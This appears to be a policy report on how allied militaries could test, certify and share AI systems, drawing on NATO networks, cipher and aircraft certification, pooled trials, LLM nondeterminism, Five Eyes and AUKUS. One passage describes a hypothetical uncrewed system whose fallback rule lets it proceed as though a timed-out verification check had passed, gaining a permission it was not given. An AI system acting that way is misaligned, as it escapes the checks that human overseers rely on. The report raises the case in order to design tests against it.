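Each network has Joining, Membership and Exit Instructions, which set out what a participant must do before it connects, while it is connected and when it leaves. The technical requirements come from successive sets of specifications called spirals. The managers approved the sixth spiral on 6 November 2025. It contains 53 instructions, refers to more than 400 standards and adds 77 improvements, which affiliates are supposed to have in place by 2030.

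A common specification saves a great deal of negotiation. If each of 43 affiliates negotiated a separate connection with every other, they would need 903 agreements (43 × 42 / 2). With a common specification, each only has to make its own system conform. Every new affiliate also makes the specification more useful to the others.

Affiliates verify one another's systems at CWIX, an annual exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where engineers connect the systems and check whether they work together. If a German program sends a tank's position to a Polish one and the tank appears in the wrong town, both teams see the error. Neither government can hide the result from the other by classifying it, as the United States did with its tests of cluster shells.

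Other exercises test the networks that forces will use. For one of them, Steadfast Cobalt 26 Alpha, NCIA sent nearly 250 specialists, who helped design the network's services, set up interoperability tests and carry out technical evaluations.

### What happens to a state that fails

Allied Command Transformation's description of Federated Mission Networking sets out several levels of participation. A state with its own infrastructure and all the essential services can run a full part of the network. A state that lacks some of the services can attach an extension, and one with no suitable infrastructure can take part as a "hosted user", relying on someone else's. The description mentions no fine or expulsion for a state that does not meet the requirements.

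A state whose equipment fails the tests could therefore presumably still join the operation, but its officers might have to use an ally's terminals. This is a sensible penalty because it protects the network without sending the state's troops home, and it is inconvenient enough to make a defence ministry want to fix the problem.

Some of NATO's own deployable communications systems were also still below the fifth spiral when NCIA's *Market Survey* (2025) asked companies how to bring them up to it. The agency describes non-compliance as a "shortfall" that makes it harder to command forces assigned to NATO, but nothing in the survey suggests that the older systems had to disconnect until they were upgraded. If NATO treated AI tests the same way, an untested model could stay in use for years while officials looked for the money to test it.

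Federated Mission Networking has nonetheless kept gaining members. It had 38 participants when the North Atlantic Council approved Ukraine's application, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has become a full-fledged participant in the Federated Mission Networking initiative*. It now has 43, including all 32 NATO members. The American counterpart is the Mission Partner Environment, for which the Pentagon introduced a new strategy in June 2026. *DISA to Develop Coalition Data-Sharing Capability Under New MPE Strategy* (Smith, 2026) reports that DISA, the Pentagon's communications agency, is to develop a way for coalitions to share data.

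### Why states accept entry conditions

Governments accepted these conditions because they wanted to be on the network. In Afghanistan, a government that refused would have had to explain to its troops why they could not see warnings that everyone else received. Joining did not require governments to change their laws on the use of force or buy the same computers.

This kind of rule is harder to evade than an ordinary NATO standard, which a state can ratify with reservations and without a timetable for implementing it. A state's email will not arrive if its server cannot exchange certificates with the network, whatever agreements its government has signed.

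This advantage does not carry over to AI automatically. A system that breaks a technical rule often cannot connect to the network, but an untested targeting program can, and its suggestions will appear on every screen looking just like those of a carefully tested one. The coalition therefore has to make testing a condition of connecting AI programs and be willing to refuse those that have not passed.

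### An AI annex to the joining instructions

NATO could do this by adding an annex on AI to the instructions for each network. The following version and its figures are illustrative and do not come from any NATO document. It applies only to AI systems whose results enter the shared network, so each state could use any other system it liked.

| Stage | What the state must do | What happens if it does not |
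|---|---|---|
| Joining | Declare each AI system, its model version and its permitted uses | The system gets no digital label, and the network rejects its results |
| Joining | File a test record that names the testers, the type of data and the error rates | The system may receive data but may not send target suggestions |
| Joining | Name a contact who can suspend the system at any hour, and who answers a test call within ten minutes | The system stays disconnected |
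| Membership | Keep logs for five years, timed by the network's common clock | Other states may block the system's suggestions |
| Membership | File a new test record before using a new model version | The old label does not work for the new version |
| Membership | Warn all users of a serious failure within an hour of discovering it | The mission commander may suspend the system for everyone |
| Exit | Keep the logs available and list the suggestions that other states received | The state must repeat the tests before it can reconnect |

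The fifth spiral already covers synchronised time across the network and ways to check that a document is authentic and unaltered. Investigators would need both to establish which model produced a suggestion and when. The label could use the same NATO standards that Maven uses to bind security markings to data.

A label is easy to check when a program sends a target in a fixed format. It would be much easier to evade with ordinary text, for the same reason that guards had trouble with Word files. An officer could ask a language model to summarise ten patrol reports and paste the answer into an email, and the network would handle it like a message she had written herself. The annex could require her to say that she had used AI, but compliance would depend on training and honesty.

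The test record would also be the state's own account of its system. That is weaker than formal certification, in which a recognised authority confirms the result. But allies could check part of it at CWIX by testing AI within a mission thread. They could feed drone footage with known civilian lorries into one country's software, pass its suggestions through a second country's headquarters and see what reached a third country's artillery. This would reveal errors that each state might miss by testing only its own part, such as a label that changed from "possible" to "confirmed" on the way.

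As with the off switch at a NATO headquarters, each contact should probably control only her own country's results, and the mission commander would need clear evidence before blocking a system for everyone. Otherwise a government might suspect the commander of blocking its software for political reasons or to favour a competing product.

### How far the comparison holds

The Afghan network's success, which people often attribute to wartime urgency, also required a workable proposal and a commander with the authority to impose it. Urgency alone was clearly not enough, since the war had been going on for more than eight years when McChrystal gave his order. Without that urgency, though, an alliance at peace might not be willing to relax its rules so far.

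NATO's top commander has some of the same authority. General Grynkewich also leads the American forces in Europe, so he could in principle order them to follow an AI annex on a NATO network. But he could not waive Washington's policies, and in peacetime most allied troops remain under national command, whereas McChrystal was dealing with troops already assigned to his operation. A government that disliked an AI annex today could keep its forces off the network until a crisis, when there would be intense pressure to admit them untested.

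The bigger difficulty is American power. Entry conditions work because exclusion hurts a state that doesn't meet them. The other allies could manage without Montenegro's software if it failed to file a test record, but disconnecting American systems for the same failure could deprive them of most of their satellite intelligence and many of their targeting tools. Everyone would know this, so Washington could probably ignore a condition that smaller states had to obey.

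The annex could reduce this problem by penalising one system at a time. The allies could refuse target suggestions from an unlabelled American model and still accept American satellite images, telephone calls and warnings. That would be a much more credible threat than disconnecting the United States altogether, although carrying it out during a battle would still take some courage.

AI also differs from the Afghan network because it can change what a message means. If a patrol reported "two lorries, possibly military", the network was meant to deliver those words, and the patrol remained responsible for them. A language model might turn the report into "a military convoy". The commander would then receive a false account of the report, even if every server worked and every certificate was valid. Interoperability tests would not catch the error unless someone compared the meaning of the message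 at both ends.

AI models also change faster than the spirals do. Affiliates have about four years to implement the sixth spiral, whereas the Pentagon wants its forces to have new AI models within 30 days of release. The list of approved versions would therefore belong in a register that officials could update daily rather than in a spiral. The Afghan programme reviewed every upgrade, which shows that testing before connection is possible during a war, but it handled far fewer changes than AI suppliers now produce.

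### The data network on the eastern flank

The US Army is leading an effort to connect the allies along NATO's border with Russia. General Christopher Donahue, who commanded US Army Europe and Africa, presented the plan in July 2025. It would start with the Baltic states. UA.News describes a common data layer that would leave each ally in control of its own information, as the Afghan network did, but the planners want it to include AI from the beginning.

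The same Army command also runs a network for its partners, which Sweden is joining. DVIDS's *Sweden Joins USAREUR-AF Mission Partner Network*, a US military news report, explains that partners connect their classified networks to share data and coordinate fire. They use Federated Mission Networking, which aligns their policies, security standards and infrastructure. Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Ängblom of the Swedish army staff said completing the connection would be "a huge milestone", partly because it would also let Sweden communicate with many other partners.

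These projects may be a faster route to common AI rules than a new NATO standard. An Army command that runs a network could require participants to declare their model versions before they join, without waiting for 32 governments to ratify the requirement. But then an American headquarters would write the entry conditions, and it would have little reason to demand test records for American models.

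Allies on the flank, such as Sweden, Poland and the Baltic states, have bargaining power because the network depends on their radars, territory and knowledge of the ground. In return for their data, they could require to be shown the model versions and error rates of any AI that uses it, and to be told promptly of failures. They would do best to ask before they connect, because a threat to withhold data will be much less believable once their own headquarters depend on the network.

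## Cipher equipment and military aircraft: two ways to certify for all members

An alliance that admits only tested AI systems to its networks has to decide whose tests to accept. NATO members settled this question long ago for other equipment, in ways that vary by the type of equipment. When a state evaluates a cipher device, which scrambles messages so that only people with the right key can read them, a NATO agency checks the evaluation. Each state certifies its own military aircraft, and other states choose whether to accept the result.

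### A central check on cipher devices

National authorities examine a cipher device before NATO does. *Certifications and approvals*, by the Swedish manufacturer Sectra, describes an evaluation that starts with how people will use the product and who might attack it, and ends with tests of each protective mechanism. Once the Dutch authorities have approved a product for use in the Netherlands, the documentation goes to NATO's evaluation agency, SECAN, for NATO approval.

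SECAN works for the Military Committee, which approved equipment itself during the Cold War. NATO's *Communications Security Equipment* (1981) shows that even the United States, which had SECAN in its capital, had to ask the committee to approve an American device for NATO information. Central approval goes back at least to 1954, when NATO cleared a Norwegian teletype device for messages of all classifications (NATO, *Approval of Electronic Mixer ETCRRM and SECAN Memorandum No. 2*, 1954).

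Approvals differ in the classification levels they cover. SECAN has cleared an encrypted mobile phone for use up to COSMIC TOP SECRET, according to NATO's product catalogue. SINA, a German encryption product, is approved for NATO SECRET, according to *NATO SECRET approval for SINA*, an announcement by its maker, secunet. An approval can also depend on how the equipment is used. SECAN found Parkhill, an American voice device, secure enough for tactical information of all classifications, according to the NATO memo *Communications Security Equipment* (1981).

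The catalogue's rules, in NATO's *Vendor Information*, accept only cipher products that come from a member state and that a member's national authority has evaluated, approved and still controls. They do not specify which classification levels need only this national approval and which also need SECAN's agreement.

Governments probably accept the second examination because one weak device can expose every ally's secrets. If a Danish headquarters receives a British plan over a sound device and forwards it over a weak one, an enemy can read the plan. If each of the 32 allies chose its own device, and each device had a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one flawed device in the alliance would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48 per cent.

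Experience would not reveal the flaw either, because an enemy who has broken a cipher secretly keeps reading messages, whereas a badly designed aircraft eventually crashes. The check also restricts a government's freedom very little, because it covers how a radio encrypts an order, not what the order may be.

A central agency can also settle disputes between allies. In July 1967, Germany circulated a paper during an argument over alleged faults in a cipher device called Alvis. SHAPE recommended an unbiased investigation by qualified experts and suggested looking for them at SECAN (NATO, 1967). Allies that compete to sell each other AI systems would need a similarly neutral body to settle their disputes.

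The main drawback of SECAN approval is how long it takes. A British device called Maxam Tactical was already going through the process in February 2026, and its maker expected it to pass in 2027 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ultra I&C's Maxam Tactical undergoing SECAN cryptographic device approval*). That would be far too slow for the Pentagon's 30-day target for new AI models.

The location of a central agency matters too, since a French company might hesitate to send its model's weights to an evaluator in Washington. The European Union divides evaluation among its members. One state's agency evaluates a cipher product, a second state's agency evaluates it again, and the EU then approves it up to a stated classification level. A Dutch agency, for example, did the second evaluation of a German encryptor on the Council of the EU's *List of Approved Cryptographic Products with completed Second-Party Evaluation*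 (2025).

### Aircraft and the right to say no

Airworthiness is an aircraft's fitness to fly safely. NATO's *STANAG 4671*, first published in 2009, sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing drones weighing 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly share airspace with other traffic. Its drafters adapted a European civil code for small aeroplanes and added parts on the data link and control station. The French air force had begun the adaptation in 2004, according to FlightGlobal.

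A drone that a national authority certifies as meeting the standard "should have streamlined approval" to fly over other members that have ratified the standard. Those members can still refuse, because the wording is only "should", and they can add reservations and requirements. Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, accepts the third edition only with extra requirements, according to its *Section 4 Chapter 2*. In an earlier version of that rule, DASA noted that designers and authorities had made little use of the standard by about 2021.

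The first edition of STANAG 4671 does not cover deliberate interference with the data link, the release of weapons, or flight in which the crew cannot predict the drone's actions. These exclusions are the most relevant part of the standard for AI, because the allies agreed on wings, engines and control stations by leaving out the functions that most resemble military AI.

AI testers could borrow one idea from the standard. A drone can receive a certificate even if it has a special military mode that falls below the required level of safety, provided its designers keep the inactive mode robustly separate from the basic aircraft. Allies could likewise accept one another's tests of a targeting system's map, messages and off switch, while each decides for itself whether to use the system's target suggestions.

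Before relying on another state's certificates, a government may want to examine the office that issues them. European states have a procedure for this called recognition, which the MAWA Forum's *EMAD R* (2025) sets out. The forum has worked since 2008 to harmonise military airworthiness rules among members of the European Defence Agency, according to the agency's *European Military Airworthiness Authorities Forum (MAWA)*.

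The authority being assessed answers a long list of questions about its legal powers, staff and methods, with evidence for each answer. The assessing authority reviews the answers, sends a team to visit, and writes a report that includes any unmet safety goals. It can accept a gap, ask for a correction or add its own checks. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate. The two authorities then sign an arrangement that can name the aircraft and the kinds of approval it covers.

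The recognising state remains responsible for its own decisions, and the recognised authority takes on no liability when someone else uses its certificates. The recognised authority must report significant changes, such as a large loss of qualified staff. The forum recommends a review every four years. A state can suspend or withdraw its recognition at any time by letter. The European Defence Agency keeps the records but cannot overrule anyone.

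In 2015, Italy, Germany, Spain and Britain used this procedure for their joint Typhoon fighter programme. According to *Italian, German, Spanish and UK MAAs conduct Recognition* (2016), they completed their answers by the spring, spent three days in each country between July and September, and signed certificates in Munich in January 2016. The process took four established authorities about a year for one shared aircraft. The article appeared within three weeks of the signing, too early to report actual savings, so it describes only the potential to avoid duplicate work.

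The visitors to Britain looked closely at whether British officials had a conflict of interest, because those responsible for delivering aircraft projects could also certify minor modifications on the regulator's behalf. NATO's AI project teams would invite the same scrutiny because they assess their own work.

### Choosing between the two for AI

The case for a central agency is strongest for AI systems whose results appear on a shared map, because one model's mistake can mislead officers from every country. NATO could require the agency to examine any such model before it is connected. Like SECAN, the agency could start from national tests instead of repeating them all. It would also need a pass mark, which the review board's missing certification standard might have helped to set.

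The allies would find it harder to agree on a pass mark for an AI model than for cipher equipment. They all want their messages to stay secret, but they may disagree about how many civilian lorries a model can be allowed to mistake for military ones. An agency that set this number would be making policy on the use of force, and governments are unlikely to hand over that power.

Recognition largely avoids the problem. The Netherlands could check whether Britain's testers can stop a project, how they label images and whether they record every failure. It could then accept a British test record for a particular version and use, and apply its own threshold. Recognition would also help with secrecy, because visitors can judge how a laboratory works without seeing every classified photograph in its test set.

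The risk is that assessors make a polite visit instead of a thorough check. European airworthiness teams allow three or four days for an assessment and do not judge whether a partner's certification code is sound, which would take months. This is workable in aviation because many military codes derive from well-established civil ones, but AI testers have far less common practice to rely on.

### What pooled trials can show

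Under either arrangement, allies could combine their test results, which would greatly help them find rare failures. In the calculation behind the 59 tests of the off switch, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p* gives very nearly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of consecutive trials without a failure.

| Clean trials | Failure rate they support, at 95% confidence | Chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses |
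|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | 26% |
| 600 | Below 0.5% | 45% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 95% |

Five allies that each run 600 trials can therefore show more by pooling their results than any of them could alone. A failure is also useful because it gives the engineers something to repair, and one failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate only to about 0.16 per cent.

The allies can add their trials together only if the trials are independent and use the same version and settings of the system in the same conditions. If all five run the same 600 images through identical copies, they have tested the system on 600 images, not 3,000. If an ally kept its failures classified and reported only its successful runs, the total would be meaningless.

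Averages can also hide a local problem. Suppose a system never fails for four of the allies but fails 0.3 per cent of the time on the fifth ally's older computers. The fifth ally has about a 16 per cent chance of seeing no failure in 600 trials. If it sees none, the combined result would seem to support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent for all five allies, although the fifth ally's real rate is three times as high.

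Trials alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aviation expects. In STANAG 4671, "extremely remote" means between one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours and one in a million. Supporting even the one-in-100,000 rate would take 300,000 flight hours without a failure, or about 34 years of continuous flight. Engineers can also calculate how an aircraft's parts fail and add backups, but they cannot yet analyse a language model's inner workings with similar confidence.

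Allies may not notice differences in their model versions, instructions or weather. Even with the same model, instructions and input, they may get different answers.

### One prompt, 80 answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

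The American AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested whether a language model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that the company's researchers ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

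The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

A server with many users groups their requests into batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the probabilities in an answer. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

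The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running language models, soon adopted the approach.

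The two versions of Feynman's birthplace are both true, so that difference is harmless. But small differences can grow when a model reasons at length. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. On another set, of 500 problems, its standard deviation was only about 1 point, so the larger variation on the first set is probably due largely to its small number of problems. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

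Different kinds of processor may produce different results even when batch size has no effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of addition on three generations of NVIDIA processors, and the main calculations then matched exactly. They also found that one model's standard instructions included the current date. When a series of runs continued into the next day, the change of date alone could make answers diverge on up to 37.6 per cent of prompts. Two allies that ran the same trials a day apart could therefore blame their hardware for a difference caused by the date.

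Image-recognition software can have a simpler form of the rounding problem. Suppose it marks a vehicle as military at a score of 0.9 or higher. If one ally's computer calculates 0.9001 and another's calculates 0.8999, only the first ally's software marks the vehicle as military.

Pooled trials are still worth running. If the load on the computers varies as much during tests as in operations, the trials already include most of its effect. An ally gets a misleading result if it tests on a lightly loaded laboratory machine and then relies on a heavily loaded one in the field.

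### Replaying a mission on allied computers

*Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes testing for these differences directly. Allies would replay the same mission inputs on the kinds of computer they use in the field. Testers would vary the load, power limits, processor speed and response times of connected tools, first separately and then together. They would also record the model version, numerical precision, drivers, permissions and fallback rules for when something goes wrong.

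The article gives the example of two uncrewed systems that must each receive a verification result before recommending that a sensor track go to another system. One gets the result in time, but the other is busier, reaches its time limit and follows its fallback rule. The delay does little harm if that rule is to ask a person, but if it is to carry on as though the check had succeeded, the software has in effect gained a new permission because its processor was overloaded.

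The proposed test would therefore allow systems to use different wording or choose different routes when two are acceptable, but it would not allow any system to gain a permission because a check timed out. This is a sensible pass mark, and allies could use it without sharing classified mission data or giving up their own hardware and national limits.

The proposal has some weaknesses. The article describes a foreseeable risk rather than a failure that has occurred in an allied exercise. Replaying a recording is also harder with an AI agent than with a simple program. If the agent on one computer chooses a different tool, it needs a reply that the recording does not contain, so testers would have to build a simulator that can respond to either choice.

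Computers can agree and still be wrong. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 independently written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Copies of the same model are even more likely to share a mistake.

### When the supplier updates the model

A certificate for an AI system should specify everything the testers held constant, including the weights, the surrounding software, the numerical precision, the processor type, the standing instructions and the permitted uses. Retesting after every change would be expensive. If a model changed every month and each version needed 3,000 new trials, five allies sharing the work would have to run 36,000 trials a year, or 7,200 each.

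The British arrangement for minor aircraft modifications suggests a way to reduce the work. Project staff could approve minor changes, such as a new colour for a warning label, and send new model weights back to the testers. But the size of a change to an AI model is a poor guide to its effects. If a supplier rewrote two sentences of the standing instructions, the model might stop reporting uncertain sightings.

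Testers can save time by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and concentrating on the cases where the answers differ. They would still need some fresh inputs, because a comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make.

Hosted models are particularly hard to certify because the supplier can change its processors or batching software without changing the model's name. A contract that requires notice of new versions would have to cover these changes too, and the supplier should keep a dated record of them for accident investigators.

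### Joint testing by Britain and the United States

Governments have begun to test frontier models together outside NATO. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let both Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release. Microsoft and CAISI planned to develop shared datasets and more reproducible methods, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The article mentions no promise by either government to accept the other's results.

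The British institute neither approves nor bans models. Its researchers often remove many of the restrictions found in public versions to learn what the models could do if misused, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. An army can learn about a dangerous ability from such a test, but the test is weak evidence of how reliably the restricted version will perform an ordinary task.

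Access is also less secure than these agreements suggest. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to American organisations. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

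Washington had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That month Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

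A central NATO agency for AI would face the same difficulty. When a state sends a cipher device to SECAN, it usually wants the alliance to approve it, so it has a reason to hand over the evidence. But most frontier models are American, and the US government may have good reasons to withhold a new one for a while, especially if the model can find flaws in American networks. If Britain's institute, one of the few bodies with such access, could not count on seeing every new model, an agency acting for 32 governments would probably wait longer.

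Recognition could shorten that wait. If the allies had already examined how CAISI works, they could use its test record from the day Washington released a model to them, and add their own trials later. The record would have to include the model version, the settings and every failure. Without those details, the allies could not combine their results with the American ones or tell whether the American results applied to their own computers.

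## Five Eyes and AUKUS: sharing more among fewer states

All 32 NATO members might take years to agree on how to test an AI system, but a few close allies could start without the others. Two smaller groups already share secrets and software that NATO as a whole does not. Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Its first pillar aims to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers other advanced technology, including AI.

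### Sharing by default

Five Eyes grew out of a secret agreement that Britain and the United States signed in 1946. They promised to share all their work on foreign communications, including intercepted messages and broken codes, unless one asked for an exception and the other agreed. By 1956 the arrangement also covered Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A Five Eyes signals-intelligence agency needs a reason to hold something back, whereas a NATO member chooses which of its reports to put into the alliance's system. This default of sharing is weaker for other kinds of intelligence, and American agencies still keep some reports from all foreigners.

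The five have common security rules for handling this material, and their agencies have posted staff to one another for decades. They also know they could lose access. In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American warship because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States then cut back the intelligence it supplied, and New Zealand waited decades to regain full access, although it never left the group. These safeguards have not prevented every betrayal. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold Russia secrets from Stone Ghost, a network the five share, for more than four years before his arrest in 2012.

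For AI, the main advantage of a group like the Five Eyes is that its members have agreed which reports all of them may read, so all five could use a model trained only on those reports. But the threat of exclusion would restrain the United States no more in this group than on NATO's networks.

### Models retrained in flight

In April 2023 the AUKUS states held their first joint AI trial, in Britain. About 70 people took part, and the states combined their equipment in a swarm that had to find and track military targets in real time, according to the UK government's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). C4ISRNET's *From drones to sonobuoys, AUKUS partners betting on AI* (2024) reports that the equipment included Blue Bear Ghost drones and British Challenger 2 tanks. Forces News (2023) also mentions a BMP OT-90, an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc.

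During the flights, the teams retrained the models to recognise new targets and immediately shared the updates among the three countries. In a war, one ally could photograph an unfamiliar enemy rocket launcher in the morning, and all three could have drones looking for it by the afternoon.

It also makes a test record out of date while the drone is still in the air. A model that learns to recognise a new launcher can get worse at recognising vehicles it was trained on earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. If someone mislabelled a fire engine as a launcher, the error would reach three armed forces at once.

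A sensible safeguard would be to keep the old version running until the new one had passed a short fixed test. A drone that classifies ten pictures a second could check 300 stored pictures of civilian vehicles in half a minute. If the new version marked none as military, that would be evidence of an error rate below 1 per cent on similar vehicles, by the same calculation as for the off switch. The governments' announcements focus on world firsts rather than error rates, so they are weak evidence of how well the retrained models worked.

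The partners went further in October 2024, when they took remote control of each other's uncrewed systems. People in the United States controlled some of them near Jervis Bay, Australia, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. Before doing this in a real operation, the two governments would need to settle whether an Australian officer could stop an Australian vessel that an American was steering, and how quickly.

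### One algorithm for three submarine hunters

All three AUKUS countries fly the P-8, an American patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. Its crew drops sonobuoys, floating microphones that send back underwater sounds. The American official Michael Horowitz told C4ISRNET that the three were working on an algorithm that would let each country's aircraft use data from the others' buoys.

Sharing sonobuoy data takes a lot of trust. According to the Australian Naval Institute, the data is highly sensitive even within Five Eyes, because it reveals where a country has placed its buoys, what they can detect and which submarines it is tracking.

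The work has moved slowly from trials into service. In December 2023 the UK government announced that British algorithms had processed data aboard American patrol aircraft for the first time. The partners compared new versions during an American exercise in March 2025 and tried the models in Australia a few months later at Talisman Sabre, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). By June 2026 an Australian P-8A had carried AUKUS algorithms for the first time, according to the department's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (2026).

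The ministers said the software processed undersea data faster. Crews also need to know how often it mistakes a whale or a trawler for a submarine. That error rate can vary from sea to sea because sound travels differently in warm shallows and cold deep water, so a model that does well off Queensland may do badly off Norway. The three countries fly over different seas, so they are well placed to find such faults if they share what they learn.

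The AUKUS countries' public statements do not make clear whether they have agreed on common rules for testing or using AI. In 2023 the UK government mentioned a "shared focus" on safe and responsible AI. Engineers from the three countries almost certainly had to agree on file formats and target names to exchange models, and they may have test procedures that remain secret. Britain and Australia have made a clearer commitment to each other. They signed a memorandum on AI safety and security, and in June 2026 their ministers promised closer cooperation on methods of testing and evaluation. That agreement does not include the United States, which supplies most of the frontier models.

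### What still needs an American licence

American arms-export rules normally require a company to get a licence before it sends a weapon abroad or shows a foreigner technical data about it. Since 1 September 2024, most such transfers among the AUKUS states have been exempt. Britain and Australia made reciprocal arrangements, according to *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project*, a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

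The final version of the rule, in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), requires the transfer to stay within the three countries. Each party must be a government body, a registered American exporter or an "Authorized User", meaning a British or Australian organisation that the governments have vetted. The largest sales still need a licence, as do any technologies on an excluded list.

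Slides from the US Bureau of Industry and Security put the "vast majority" of military items within the exemption. But the exclusions, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* sets out, include some of the technology that the three most want to develop together:

- Acoustic systems that detect and classify submarines, with directly related technical data. Software like the shared P-8 algorithm could fall under this entry.
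- Classified techniques for making underwater drones harder to detect.
- Military items that fit no other category, unless the State Department specifically allows them. This could catch new kinds of AI.
- Missile technology and cluster munitions.

The governments can still share excluded items. An older exemption covers many transfers that the US government makes itself or has a company make for it, and the AUKUS algorithms may have been transferred under it. In February 2026, American and Australian officials exchanged letters promising to use both exemptions as fully as possible, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026).

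By the end of 2025 there were more than 700 Authorized Users. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia and found that the excluded list ruled out the exemption for about 18 per cent of them. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, which is quick for a licence but too slow for a model that engineers retrain in flight. The 18 per cent does not measure how much trade the list blocks, because companies that use the exemption file no request and others may give up before applying.

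Critics think the list is still too long. In Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS nations should exempt more tech from trade controls, researcher says* (2025), the researcher, Corben, complained that the controls can determine whether an Australian technician may even look at a piece of technology. In May 2026 the three defence ministers promised practical steps to narrow the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). Each country also keeps its own list, and the State Department expects the three lists will never match perfectly.

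American export controls cover advice as well as equipment. The State Department confirmed that an American company can need a licence to provide classified services for certain classified intelligence equipment, even if it sends no American hardware or data. An American laboratory might therefore need permission before helping Australia test an Australian AI system. The department could exempt testing and fault reports, which make a shared system safer without giving anyone a new weapon.

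The exemption governs who may receive technology and does not address whether the technology works. One commenter told the department that the three countries also needed common cyber-security standards, and the department replied that this was outside the scope of the rule.

### Advice on frontier AI and AI agents

The Five Eyes cyber-security agencies have tried to give common advice on AI. In May 2025, agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand urged organisations to check where their training data came from and use digital signatures to detect tampering. Guidance from May 2026 described more than 23 categories of risk from AI agents and other autonomous systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* (2026).

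On 22 June 2026 the heads of the five countries' agencies warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NDTV's *'The Timeline Is Months'*. Other reports attribute the statement to the cyber agencies, which is more plausible than NDTV's attribution to a council that reviews intelligence agencies' work, because government cyber-security websites published it. The agencies recommended repairing software faster, tightening access controls and practising for emergencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Five Eyes Agencies Urge Leaders to Strengthen Cyber Resilience in AI Era* (2026). They also encouraged organisations to use AI to find flaws earlier.

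In their three-page June statement, the agencies urge leaders to act but do not require them to, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years*. A government can turn such advice into a rule for its own staff. CISA, the American cyber agency, has set tighter deadlines for fixing the most dangerous flaws, but its directives apply to American civilian agencies, so they do not cover the Australian navy.

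The agencies issued their warning ten days after Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, which ended Australian agencies' access to Mythos. Four of the five governments were therefore telling companies to use AI for defence when their own officials could not use some of the best defensive models. If the five had agreed to consult before restricting a model, the other four might have had time to ask for an exception.

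### The AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon also runs a wider forum, the AI Partnership for Defense, which its AI office, then called the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 2020. The first two meetings covered ethical principles and preparing data, and 16 countries were taking part by the third, in May 2021, according to the center's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense*. Eleven now belong to NATO, and the others are Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

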